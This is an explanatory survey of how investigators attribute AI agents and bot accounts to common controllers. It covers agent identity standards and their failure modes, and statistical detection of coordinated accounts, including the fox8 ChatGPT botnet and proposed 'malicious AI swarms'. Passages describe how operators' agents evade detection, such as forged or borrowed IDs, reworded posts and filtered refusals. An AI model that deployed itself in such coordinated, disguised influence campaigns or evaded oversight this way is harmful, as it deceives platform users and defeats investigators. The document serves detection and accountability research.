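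Each record also contains a hash of the agent's previous record. A hash is a short string computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different string. If someone alters the fifth record, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the sixth. But an agent that never logs an action leaves no gap, since its next record links to the last one it logged. The other party's records might then be the only ones that reveal the action.

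Hood connects different agents' chains by requiring each record to cite any earlier action by another agent on which it depends. A3's first record, for example, would cite the record in which A0 delegated the work, so an investigator could trace A3's work back to A0. By the same rule, A2's answer in the spreadsheet should cite B1's question. But an ordinary spreadsheet doesn't store B1's identifier or the hash of its record, which A2 would need for the citation.

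A single author developed AGTP's identifier chain and submitted it independently of any IETF working group. The May 2026 version was informational, meaning it was not intended to become a standard, and was due to expire on 27 November 2026. There is no known evidence that deployers use the chain.

Signed requests have more support but record less. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how bots can sign the requests they send to websites. The bot's provider publishes a public key at a web address, and the bot signs its request with the matching private key. The bot also includes the key's web address, the time of signing and an expiry time in the request. The website fetches the public key to check the signature. It can then recognise the provider on later visits, even if the bot's network address has changed.

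A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the part of the request that the signature covers. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Several parties can sign the same request, which preserves evidence that each handled it, but their signatures don't show whether one party delegated to another. A bot can abandon its web address and set up another, and the protocol doesn't try to stop this because it is meant for honest bots that want websites to recognise them.

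Grouping requests by signature could therefore produce the wrong groups. If the two deployers held the keys, then A0, A1 and A2 would share North's address with all of North's other customers. A3 would share South's address with B1, although the two have no link of either kind, and nothing would connect A3 to A0.

This document became an official working-group draft in September 2026. It is on the IETF's standards track, but it isn't a finished standard and may change. People at Cloudflare and Google wrote it, and it mentions that existing deployments still send an earlier form of one of the headers. So the method is in use to some extent, but there are no known figures for how many bots sign their requests or how many websites check the signatures.

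NIST, the US standards institute, has so far produced principles and plans. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would link agents to the people they act for, log which agent took each action, and track where prompts and data came from. It would start with agents inside organisations and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. If Ana ran her team inside a company, Ben's agent would be one of those external agents.

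The proposal attracted more than 600 responses. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST has widened the project to include consumer uses and is looking first for baseline requirements, such as how to distinguish agents from people and establish who delegated a task. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, be traceable to whoever launched it, and leave a record that it cannot alter.

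That would cover the controller and, if the principle extends to sub-agents, the parent. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. The event listing for Galluzzo's talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, scheduled for 10 November 2026, still described the demonstration project as planned.

| Specification | Status in autumn 2026 | What it would record about a group | Evidence of use |
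|---|---|---|---|
| AGNTCY IDs | The project's own specification | One ID for the whole system | No known figures |
| AGTP identifier chain | Independent draft by one author | Controller, task, times, requests and responses, and citations between agents' records | None known |
| Signed bot requests | IETF working-group draft | Holder of the key, time of signing | Some deployments, no known figures |
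| NIST agent identity project | Principles published, demonstration planned | Controller and a log of actions, in principle | None yet |

Neither AGTP's identifier fields nor the signed requests include the model version, although the system code that Chan and colleagues propose would supply it. A bigger gap is the lack of a record when agents make contact through a third party's page or file. Both the agents' deployers and the host of that page or file would have to take part in recording it.

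### How the records fail

An attacker can alter a genuine ID in transit, forge a new one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. In the example, changing the parent listed in A3's ID would remove A3 from Ana's group. A forged ID could make Ben's agent look like a descendant of A0, and attaching a copy of A2's ID to an unrelated agent would make that agent's actions look like Ana's.

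Chan and colleagues note that existing technology can make all of this harder. Encrypted connections protect an ID in transit, a digital signature shows who issued it, and provenance standards can tie it to a particular output. But these defences rely on keys staying secret. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge access tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. In September, NIST (2026) announced its finished guidelines on such tokens, which cover protecting keys and logging token use. Hood acknowledges that AGTP's chain gives no protection if an attacker obtains an agent's key. The remedy is to revoke the agent's identity and treat its later records as suspect.

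Borrowed IDs are harder to detect because they pass every technical check. If Ana let Ben's agent use her login, its requests would carry a genuine credential and an investigator would attribute them to her. Biometric Update reports that agents often run under shared or borrowed credentials, which can make it impossible to tell which agent acted and for whom. Chan and colleagues suggest that people may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could damage its reputation. They add that someone with an ID can use a service and pass the benefit to someone without one, as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor.

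Agents without a deployer may have no ID. For these, the paper suggests a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues security certificates to websites. Software for running AI models could request an ID in the same way. But no deployer could confirm the agent's parent, task or contacts, so those entries would be only as reliable as the person who supplied them.

Users can also break a lineage link without trying to hide anything. If someone copies a conversation from one instance into another by hand, the second instance continues the first one's work but has no recorded ancestor. The deployer could look for similar inputs among the same user's instances, but Chan and colleagues regard this as more invasive and perhaps appropriate only where the stakes are high. It would also miss a conversation pasted into another deployer's system.

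Borrowed and copied IDs can make outsiders look like members of the group. Hand-copied context and agents without IDs make the group look smaller than it is, so a missing link is weak evidence that two agents are unconnected.

An authentic ID can also be wrong. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card, so an ID that linked to the card could have been misleading. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to show what went wrong. They recommend that investigators not treat IDs as the only or conclusive evidence.

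### How many parties are behind the IDs

Even if every ID is genuine, one party may hold many of them. In a 2002 paper on Sybil attacks, Douceur examined whether members of a network can prevent this by themselves. In his model, members know one another only through the messages they exchange, and each has limited computing power, storage and bandwidth. No central authority certifies that two identities belong to different parties. A member can accept a new identity either because it has tested the identity directly or because identities it has already accepted vouch for it.

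A direct test might require each identity to solve a puzzle that would fully occupy one machine. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with ρ times that member's resources can pass as at least ⌊ρ⌋ identities (ρ rounded down). With 50 times the resources, it can pass as at least 50. The number is limited only if the tests happen simultaneously. Otherwise, the attacker can keep solving puzzles one at a time, each under a new name.

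Vouching has a similar weakness. If newcomers need three vouchers, three dishonest members can vouch for any number of false identities. Even a single attacker with no more resources than the weakest honest member can exploit the system if honest members test newcomers at different times, because it can pass one member's test under one name and the next member's under another. With *c* honest members and *q* required vouchers, it can obtain ⌊*c*/*q*⌋ false identities, or 200 if there are 600 honest members and newcomers need three vouchers.

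Because of these two weaknesses, the members would need to have nearly equal resources and coordinate their tests across the whole network. Douceur dismissed these assumptions as unrealistic, and they look no more realistic for agents, since anyone with enough money can rent more computing power.

A central authority solves the problem only if it checks that applicants are different parties. Signed bot requests don't involve such a check, and a provider can publish keys at as many addresses as it controls. AGTP relies on the platform that issues an agent's identity to verify the agent's owner, so AGTP's owner records are only as reliable as that platform's checks.

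Proof of personhood is meant to give each person exactly one credential. One method is to hold gatherings in many places at the same time, since nobody can attend two at once. This is a physical version of the simultaneous tests in Douceur's model. Another method scans each applicant's iris and compares the scan with a registry of earlier applicants. Attending in person is inconvenient, biometric data creates privacy risks, and people who can't reach or afford the equipment are excluded. People could also lend or sell their credentials.

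A reliable proof-of-personhood system would make it harder for one person to pose as hundreds of controllers. Moltbook could have used one to count the people behind its agents directly. But as Chan and colleagues point out, proof of personhood identifies a unique human anonymously and doesn't identify AI systems. It would show that A0 and B1 have different people behind them, but not that A2 answered B1's question. Some systems also prevent separate services from recognising the same person, so an investigator who combined the services' data still could not match that person's accounts.

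### Privacy

The record that would help an investigator reconstruct Ana's group would also show what Ana was working on, which pages her agents read and whom they dealt with. Ben would be in it too, although his only connection with Ana is one question about burrs.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge several risks of this kind. Even if an identifier contains no name, the times and details of an agent's activity may reveal who its user is. An attacker could obtain a deployer's database linking IDs to accounts, or a government could demand it. Companies could track an ID across services, as they track people with cookies, and learn a lot about the user of an assistant that runs for months. Services might also use the information to rank users and turn some away unfairly.

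Lineage links make such tracking easier. Even if each of Ana's agents used a new identifier that couldn't be tied to the others, their links to a common parent would connect them.

One reply is selective disclosure, in which different parties see different parts of the ID. The spreadsheet host might learn only that A2 has a valid ID and where to report abuse. South could keep A3's parent link private, and only the authorities could learn Ana's name. Cryptographic methods can also prove a limited fact, for example that two agents have the same controller, without revealing who it is. But Chan and colleagues concede that whoever receives the information can pass it on.

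Selective disclosure can also hide the links that investigators need. If A0 used a different identifier with every service, companies could not track it across the web, but two services comparing records could not tell they had dealt with the same agent. The deployer could keep a private list of which identifiers belong together and disclose it under a court order. An investigation would then take longer, and someone would need grounds for suspicion before investigators could see the links.

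The other reply is to require IDs only where the stakes are high. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with services that let AI systems make large financial transactions or contact people. They think agents without IDs should still have access, though a service might limit how many requests those agents can make. The time records are kept could also depend on the use, just as financial institutions must keep certain records for a set period.

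Under such a policy, the scammer's sub-agents would have to identify themselves to the telephone service or accept restrictions, while Ana's agents could research grinders without IDs. The policy works fairly well for lineage, because an agent that presents an ID to a bank or telephone service can present its ancestor links too. It works less well for contact links, because agents with different controllers could make a plan on a public page that requires no IDs and then approach the bank separately. The bank would have a valid ID for each agent but no record of contact between them.

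## Finding groups from what accounts do

When no identity record connects two accounts, an investigator can still compare what they do. On social media, outsiders rarely have any other evidence. The standard method is to record each account's actions, score how similar each pair of accounts is, and look for groups with high scores. This produces a similarity network, a graph in which an edge joins two accounts whose behaviour is unusually similar.

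In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) described a general form of the method and tested it on five kinds of behaviour on Twitter. Several earlier detectors, each built for one kind of behaviour, are special cases of it. Later studies mostly keep the early steps but differ in their criteria for which edges and accounts matter.

### Choosing a behaviour

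The method starts with a guess about what the group is trying to do. Accounts that promote a website probably share links to it, while accounts that promote a politician may repost the same messages. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, compared five behaviours on Twitter:

- sharing the same links
- reposting the same posts
- using the same hashtags in the same order
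- writing nearly identical text
- reposting the same accounts very quickly, for example within 10 seconds

Four of these only require counting. To compare the text, the researchers used a language model to turn each tweet into a list of numbers. They linked two accounts if any of their tweets scored at least 0.7 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. This signal weakens when bots reword every post.

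Some behaviours are suspicious on their own. Twitter let users change their handles, and Pacheco and colleagues found 23 accounts that took the same handle within five days. Another six accounts rotated seven handles, some supporting Donald Trump and some opposing him, and seemed to be raising money from both sides. Unrelated accounts are unlikely to take turns using a handle, even if they share the same news stories, so the researchers kept every edge in this network.

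### Scoring a pair of accounts

Suppose an investigator has the links that 1,000 accounts posted in a month. The investigator builds a table with a row for each account and a column for each link, and enters how often the account posted the link. Here are three of the rows:

| | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that posted it | 500 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
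| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The usual score is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two rows have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. If *aⱼ* and *cⱼ* are the entries of A and C for link *j*, then:

```
similarity(A, C) = Σ aⱼcⱼ / ( √Σaⱼ² × √Σcⱼ² )
```

A and B have a similarity of 1. A and C have a similarity of 1/(√3 × √2), or about 0.41, which seems high given that they share only a link that half of the accounts posted.

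TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects this by giving rare actions more weight. With *N* accounts in total, of which *n* posted the link, each entry becomes:

```
weight = (times the account posted the link) × ln(N / n)
```

Link 1 now has a weight of ln(1000/500), or 0.69, while links 2 and 4 have 5.30 and link 3 has 5.52. The cosine similarity of A and C falls to 0.69² / (7.68 × 5.34), or about 0.01, while the similarity of A and B stays at 1.

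The weights don't help with accounts that do very little. If two accounts each posted link 1 and nothing else, each row has a single entry and their similarity is 1, however small the weight. A popular link could therefore create a large group of unrelated accounts that match perfectly. To avoid this, researchers drop accounts with few actions. Pacheco and colleagues required at least ten retweets in one study and eight tweets in another.

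### Keeping the strongest edges

Link 1 alone makes 124,750 pairs of accounts similar to some degree, so the investigator has to discard most edges. The simplest rule is to keep a fixed share of the strongest edges. Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5% when they studied retweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation in Syria, and the top 1% when they compared images from the Hong Kong protests.

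In the example, the top 0.5% would be about 624 edges. A group of 20 accounts that all match has only 190 edges between its members, so at least 434 of the 624 would involve an account outside the group. If no group existed, the cut-off would still keep 624 edges. A percentile cut-off finds the pairs that are most alike, but testing whether they are more alike than chance would explain requires a null model, which calculates how much similarity independent accounts would show.

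Luceri and colleagues removed accounts instead of edges. Their reasoning was that an account moderately similar to many others may be more suspicious than one that closely resembles a single account. They used eigenvector centrality, which gives an account a high score if its neighbours also have high scores:

```
xᵢ = (1/λ) × Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ
```

Here *xᵢ* is the score of account *i*, *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of its edge to account *j*, and λ is the network's largest eigenvalue, a constant that makes the scores consistent with one another.

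Researchers tested two approaches, edge filtering and removing accounts with low centrality, on 49 million tweets. Some tweets came from accounts that Twitter had attributed to state-backed operations, in six national datasets, and the rest came from ordinary users who had used the same hashtags at the same time. With the cut-offs of earlier studies, edge filtering had an average AUROC between 0.47 and 0.61, depending on the behaviour, which is close to chance. Tuning the cut-offs on the known cases raised this to between 0.52 and 0.72. Removing accounts with low centrality improved precision by 0.42 on average compared with edge filtering, at similar recall.

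Some of that success may be due to how much each account posted. The Chinese dataset has about 2,700 tweets for each account in the operation and 46 for each ordinary user, because the researchers had at most 100 tweets from any ordinary user. An account with more tweets has more chances to match another account. The paper acknowledges that such differences could separate the two populations by themselves.

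An investigator who keeps only central accounts can also miss an entire group. Suppose a network contains one group of 68 accounts and another of 16, with a perfect match between every pair within each group and no edges between the groups. All 16 accounts in the smaller group then have a centrality of 0, because the largest eigenvalue belongs to the larger group.

If some members are already known, a classifier can learn from their positions in the network. On all six datasets combined, Luceri and colleagues' classifier had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70. But *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found that a classifier performed worse when the test data included legitimate communities or campaigns that were not in its training data.

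### Finding communities

The simplest way to divide the remaining network is to put two accounts in the same group whenever a path of edges connects them. One stray edge is then enough to merge two groups. Community detection is more tolerant, since it looks for groups with many edges inside them and few between them. The popular Louvain and Leiden algorithms do this by moving accounts between groups to increase a quantity called modularity:

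```
Q = Σ over groups [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]
```

For each group, *L* is the total weight of the edges inside it, *d* is the sum of its members' edge weights, and *m* is the total weight of all edges in the network. The squared term is the share of weight that would fall inside the group if edges were placed at random.

In a network of eight accounts in two groups of four, each account matches every other account in its group, and one stray edge connects the groups, for a total of 13 edges of weight 1. Treating all eight accounts as one group gives a modularity of 0, while splitting them into the two groups of four gives 12/13 − 1/2, or 0.42, so the algorithm splits them.

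In *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020), Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues compared the retweets of 10,782 accounts, the most active 1% of retweeters. They built a network from these comparisons and removed edges that carried little statistical information. Instead of choosing a single cut-off for how similar linked accounts had to be, they raised the threshold in small steps and ran community detection at each one. They could then see how high the threshold could go before each community broke up.

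Of the seven communities, campaigners against the loan charge, a tax on certain disguised payments, held together longest as weaker edges were removed. Most of them remained when only the strongest 10% of edges were left. A group that mainly attacked Labour over antisemitism began to break up when around the strongest 45% were left. Supporters of the main parties formed large, loose communities with a tighter core. The most tightly coordinated groups were small campaigns, at least two of them run by activists with a public cause. Coordination was largely unrelated to how bot-like the accounts looked.

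*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2022) used tweets from the same election and labelled an account coordinated if it had an edge in the top 1%. This made it easy to compare coordinated accounts with others, and the paper found that the coordinated ones retweeted sooner. But a yes-or-no label can't show that one community is much more tightly coordinated than another.

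### Time, layers and changing groups

A short time window produces fewer chance matches but misses accounts that act further apart. Pacheco and colleagues used 30-minute intervals to look for groups promoting cryptocurrencies to sell at a profit. Intervals with fixed boundaries can miss posts made two minutes apart, at 9:59 and 10:01, yet match posts made at 10:01 and 10:29. A window that slides along with the posts avoids this. Many of the groups they found were coordinating to post spam about other subjects.

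Detecting a group by only one behaviour misses members who use another. The table shows the share of known operation accounts that appeared in each of Luceri and colleagues' Twitter networks.

| Dataset | Fast reposts | Same reposts | Same links | Hashtag sequences | Similar text | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12% | 58% | 77% | 17% | 32% | 84% |
| Cuba | 71% | 94% | 44% | 82% | 73% | 97% |
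| Egypt and UAE | 11% | 76% | 89% | 70% | 81% | 96% |
| Iran | 22% | 62% | 61% | 25% | 64% | 87% |
| Russia | 34% | 59% | 94% | 60% | 90% | 97% |
| Venezuela | 61% | 85% | 91% | 38% | 77% | 96% |

These shares are upper limits on recall, since an account missing from a network can't be found in it. Links would have been the best choice for Russia and the worst for Cuba, but an investigator seldom knows this beforehand. The last column comes from a fused network, which joins two accounts if any of the five networks does. Ranking accounts by their centrality in it gave an average AUROC of 0.83. The fused network didn't beat the best single behaviour in every dataset, but its results were more consistent.

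Groups also change over time, so a network built from a whole year of posts can merge two campaigns that used the same accounts at different times. Daily networks may show only the members active that day. In one of Pacheco and colleagues' daily networks, the largest group had 404 accounts, all posting through an app that tweeted at Trump whenever someone died from gun violence. Over a longer period, the same group had 1,175 accounts.

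Each of these choices can go wrong in a way that is visible in the output.

| Error | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Popular actions have too much weight | One huge, dense group whose members share only famous posts or links |
| Accounts with few actions stay in | Perfect similarity based on one or two actions |
| Time window too long | Groups of accounts that are merely awake at the same hours |
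| Time window too short | Pairs and isolated accounts where there should be a group |
| Threshold too low | Separate groups joined by a few weak edges |
| Threshold too high | A small core whose other members have disappeared |
| Only one behaviour | A clean group, with similar accounts outside it that act in another way |
| All behaviours merged | A group whose parts have no behaviour in common |
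| One network for a long period | Members who were never active at the same time |

### Coordinated accounts on TikTok

TikTok users mostly post videos and rarely repost, so it was unclear whether a method from Twitter would work there. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025), Luceri, Salkar and colleagues tried it on about 793,000 videos related to the US presidential election, which 238,000 users posted in August and September 2024.

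The researchers built a separate network for each behaviour and each month, using TF-IDF and cosine similarity for everything except text. For hashtag sequences and links, they kept the most central 2% of accounts. For synchronised posting, they kept the strongest 0.5% of edges, then the most central 5% of the remaining accounts. They had no list of known coordinated accounts, so they inspected each group by hand.

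| Behaviour | August 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Same hashtag sequence | 68 accounts, every pair linked | 68 accounts, 98% of pairs linked |
| Links to the same site | 16 accounts, every pair linked | 33 accounts, including many from August |
| Synchronised posting | Four groups: supporters of a candidate, "news" accounts, merchandise sellers and stock-market accounts | Two main groups: appeals for donations to families in Gaza, and supporters of a candidate |

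In the August hashtag group, all 68 usernames began with the name of the same candidate. The accounts posted one after another, less than five minutes apart, and their videos had the same watermark. More than a third of the videos had AI-generated voices. None of these features was used to build the hashtag network, so they are separate evidence that the group was real. In *Beyond Disinformation*, Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) recommend accumulating evidence this way because an investigator usually can't verify intent directly.

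Six other signals produced no convincing groups. Two were based on Duets and Stitches, features that let users put their own video beside or after someone else's, which ordinary users routinely do to argue with politicians. Links in comments were too rare to help, and accounts that replied to the same people were partisans who showed no sign of synchronised posting. Comments resembled one another mainly because people were reacting to the same video.

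Comparing video transcripts failed because many people had reposted the same clips from rallies and news programmes. The comparison doesn't give rare transcripts more weight, as TF-IDF would, so a speech that thousands of people reposted counts as much as a script that only five accounts used. Adding this weighting might help, but the study didn't try it.

Searching for each behaviour turned up overlapping but different sets of accounts. Of the candidate's supporters who posted in sync in September, 38.2% were also found through hashtag sequences. Luceri and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound. They also note that new campaigns in September obscured groups from August, perhaps partly because a large, dense group pushes the centrality of smaller ones towards zero, as described above. Only a small fraction of the accounts they identified had been suspended or removed.

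A common measure for tracking a group from one month to the next is the Jaccard coefficient, the number of accounts on both months' lists divided by the number on at least one. It falls below 1 when a group gains accounts, even if none leave. If all 16 accounts in the August link group had returned among September's 33, the coefficient would be 16/33, or 0.48.

### Keeping time and behaviours separate

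In *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) treat retweets, hashtags, mentions and links as four layers of one network, known as a multiplex network, and search for communities across all four at once. They keep the layers separate, arguing that fusing them lets a group hide its real connections among many irrelevant ones. They also avoid fixed time windows.

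Within each layer, the edge between accounts *u* and *v* has the weight:

```
w(u, v) = Σ over shared items k, Σ over time gaps Δt [ e^(−βΔt) / (nₖ − 1) ]
```

An item might be a link or hashtag, and *nₖ* is the number of accounts that used it. Each time one account uses the item, the formula measures the time until the other account next uses it. The constant β determines how quickly a match counts for less as that time grows.

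Suppose β is 0.5 per minute. If A and B post the link that 5 accounts shared, two minutes apart, this adds e⁻¹/4, or 0.092, to their edge. If they post it 20 minutes apart, it adds only about 0.00001. The link that 500 accounts shared adds 0.0007 even when they post it two minutes apart. Unlike cosine similarity, the weight grows with repetition, so if A and B share ten links that 5 accounts shared, and post each one two minutes apart, the links add 0.92 in total.

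Each layer has its own β, since a gap that means little for links may mean a lot for retweets. The researchers choose β without labelled data by trying many values and keeping the one that gives the highest modularity. The Leiden algorithm then finds the communities. The method uses the timing of accounts' actions, but it produces a single set of groups for the whole period, so it doesn't track changes in a group's membership.

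The researchers first simulated 6 coordinated accounts among 40 ordinary ones. The method found the group perfectly when its members acted in bursts. When they took turns being active, a single layer split them into two groups, but adding a second layer fixed this.

They then compared 20 methods, including five versions of their own, on 26 labelled datasets of information operations. The table gives the average rank of some of these methods. A rank of 1 would mean that a method came first on every dataset.

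| Method | Weighted precision | All six measures |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplex, four layers | 3.12 | 5.10 |
| Same mentions within five minutes | 3.38 | 4.74 |
| Same hashtags within five minutes | 5.58 | 5.18 |
| Time-aware retweet layer alone | 5.85 | 5.67 |
| Same hashtag sequence | 13.35 | 12.94 |
| Same retweets | 15.35 | 15.04 |

The multiplex method came first on weighted precision, but a much simpler method that matches mentions within five minutes was almost level with it and did better across all six measures. These comparisons use ranks, which don't show how large the differences were. The main advantage of the multiplex method is that an investigator doesn't have to guess which behaviour to look at.

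Weighted precision is the researchers' own measure. If a group has *n* members, of whom a share *p* are truly coordinated, the measure is Σ*np*² / Σ*np*, with *p* set to 0 for accounts left on their own. The score is higher when an analyst could safely flag whole groups. Accounts left on their own add nothing to either sum, so a detector that paired up 2 members of a 20-account group and left the other 18 alone would score a perfect 1. This matters for the multiplex method, whose best group had high precision but low recall.

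Hashtag sequences ranked near the bottom in this comparison, although they had produced some of the clearest groups on TikTok. The two results are compatible because accounts that repeat a long sequence of hashtags are very likely to be connected, but many coordinated accounts never do so. The TikTok study had no labels for coordinated accounts, so there was no way to count the ones it missed.

Iannucci and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of modularity, which is that it assigns every account to some community, including accounts whose similarity is slight and accidental. In sparse networks it can also find communities that don't exist. The method gives an analyst a list of groups to examine, but most of the accounts in them may belong to ordinary users.

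## Finding groups when the posts no longer look alike

Comparing the text of posts works well against bots that copy and paste. Someone who wanted fifty accounts to praise a coffee grinder once had to reuse a few reviews or pay people to write new ones. A language model can now write fifty different reviews for very little money. One account might complain about an old grinder and another might ask about noise, while a third posts pictures of a dog for a week before mentioning coffee. The accounts can also stay in character for months if the controller's software includes each account's persona and past posts in every prompt.

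An investigator can compare the meaning of posts instead of their exact wording, as Luceri and colleagues did on Twitter. Many rewritten posts will still score as similar, but real customers also write about noise and burrs, so a threshold low enough to catch every rewritten review will also catch many real ones. Unconnected agents that run on the same model can also produce similar text. Text has therefore become weaker evidence for or against a connection. Traces such as when an account acts, whom it engages with and where it logs in matter more, because rewriting a post doesn't change them.

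### The fox8 botnet

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes a group of Twitter bots that appears to have used ChatGPT to write posts and replies, mainly to promote cryptocurrency content. ChatGPT often called itself an AI language model when it refused a request. The bots' operator did not filter out these refusals, so the bots posted them as tweets.

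The researchers searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand, and 76 probably belonged to people who were sharing ChatGPT's output. But some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. The researchers picked out the 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three and used the other 7,972 as a comparison group.

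These two numbers add up to 9,112, which implies that every bot in the dataset posted the phrase at least once. Any bot that never posted a refusal would be missing from the dataset, so the botnet may have been larger than 1,140 accounts.

The websites pointed to a single operator. All three were registered within two days in February 2023, shared a network address, and seemed to use the same design template. But on average only about 3% of a bot's tweets linked to them. The rest were original tweets, replies and retweets, along with selfies taken from other people's pages, so anyone who looked at one account at a time would have had little reason to suspect it.

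This is also why Botometer failed. Botometer scores individual accounts from 0 to 5 using more than 1,000 features of their profiles, posts and contacts. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, and with a cut-off of 2.5, it classified almost all of the fox8 bots as human.

Yang and Menczer also tried two detectors of AI-written text. GPTZero gave probabilities near zero even to the refusals. OpenAI's classifier did better, and the researchers averaged its scores over each account's tweets. On a test set with equal numbers of bots and people, the best cut-off gave an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

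```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

On a random sample of 1,986 Twitter accounts, however, the same cut-off flagged 815, or 41%. The researchers inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Very short tweets caused many of the errors. For example, the word "amen" scored over 60, above the cut-off of 52.7. Detectors have changed since 2023, but a two-word tweet still contains little text for any of them to analyze.

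An operator who filters out refusals, or uses a model that doesn't refuse, would avoid the mistake that exposed fox8. Yang and Menczer expected later botnets to do this and thought there were probably many more like fox8 that had not been found.

### Malicious AI swarms

The fox8 bots used a language model mainly to write. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a January 2026 policy article in *Science*, is about more capable systems. It defines a malicious AI swarm by five conditions, which fox8 only partly meets.

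| Condition | fox8 |
|---|---|
| Keeps persistent identities and memory | Fake personas, but no evidence of memory |
| Coordinates towards shared objectives while varying tone and content | Yes |
| Adapts in real time to engagement, platform cues and human responses | Wrote replies, but apparently followed preset rules |
| Operates with minimal human oversight | Unknown |
| Can deploy across platforms | Yang and Menczer studied it only on Twitter |

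There is little evidence that anyone has deployed a swarm that meets all five. Schroeder and colleagues point to deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of web domains, apparently so that language models will absorb them in training. Both used automation for influence, but the article doesn't show that either involved agents that adapt and coordinate with little oversight. There might be no confirmed case because a successful swarm would be hard to recognise, but that difficulty isn't evidence that one exists.

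For detection, the article mainly proposes that platforms continuously scan live activity for coordination that is statistically unlikely among independent accounts, and that outsiders audit the results. The scans would examine where posts come from and how accounts act together, so nobody would have to judge whether a post is true. Users could also turn on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts with a high swarm score. Stronger account verification would make false identities harder to create, and an international observatory would pool evidence from researchers, journalists and whistleblowers.

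Schroeder and colleagues also want researchers to run simulated swarms on artificial social networks and test detectors against them. They suggest that simulation may be the only reliable way to study how swarms behave, because defenders can't see the agents' decision-making. Platforms can't see it, but a deployer that keeps logs can see much of it. A detector that works on simulated swarms may also fail on real ones whose operators made different choices.

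The article doesn't test any of these measures. It acknowledges that genuine grassroots campaigns also come in bursts, that attackers could train swarms to imitate those campaigns, and that swarms could send false reports to the shields. Platforms may have little incentive to look for swarms, since fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Its stated aim is therefore to make attacks more expensive and easier to discover, not to prevent them all.

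### Network traffic

Researchers were grouping bots by behaviour long before language models could write convincing posts. *BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008) looks for botnets in the security sense, meaning networks of computers that malware has put under an operator's control. Earlier detectors mostly looked for particular ways of sending commands, which operators kept changing. BotMiner instead assumes that bots under one operator communicate in similar ways and do similar things.

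BotMiner first groups computers by how they communicate with outside addresses. For each computer and address it contacts, BotMiner records the number of connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second. This doesn't require reading the messages, so it also works if they are encrypted. BotMiner separately groups computers by suspicious activity, such as sending spam or scanning other machines for weaknesses. It then uses the Jaccard coefficient to measure how much the two sets of groups overlap.

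If five computers send spam, six communicate in a similar way and four do both, the overlap is 4/7, or 0.57. A computer's score is the sum of such overlaps across all its groups, including overlaps between different kinds of suspicious activity. Neither kind of evidence would be enough alone, because ordinary file-sharing programs can communicate much like a botnet and many people download software.

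The researchers recorded ten days of traffic on a university network and added recordings of eight botnets, one at a time, to the second day. BotMiner detected all eight. It found every bot in six of them, 3 of 4 bots in another and 258 of 259 in the last. In the original ten days of traffic, without the botnets, it wrongly flagged between 0 and 9 computers a day, at most about 1% of those active.

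These results are somewhat weaker than they look. The recordings of the three largest botnets lacked some of the suspicious activity, so the researchers either assumed it would be detectable or confirmed this in separate runs. The other five botnets had only four computers each, in a controlled setting.

BotMiner's definition of a botnet also excludes bots that each receive different commands and do unrelated things. That was reasonable in 2008, when controlling bots individually took a lot of effort. An orchestrator can now give every sub-agent a different task. And if the agents all communicate with a popular AI provider, their traffic may resemble that of the provider's other customers.

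### Timing and shared targets

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) applies a similar idea to accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Its system, SynchroTrap, records each action as an account, a time and an object. The object is either something the operator needs, such as a network address, or something the operator wants to affect, such as a page to "like". Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.

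Suppose account A uploads ten photos from one address in a week and account B uploads eight from the same address. If six of them match, the similarity is:

```
6 / (10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5
```

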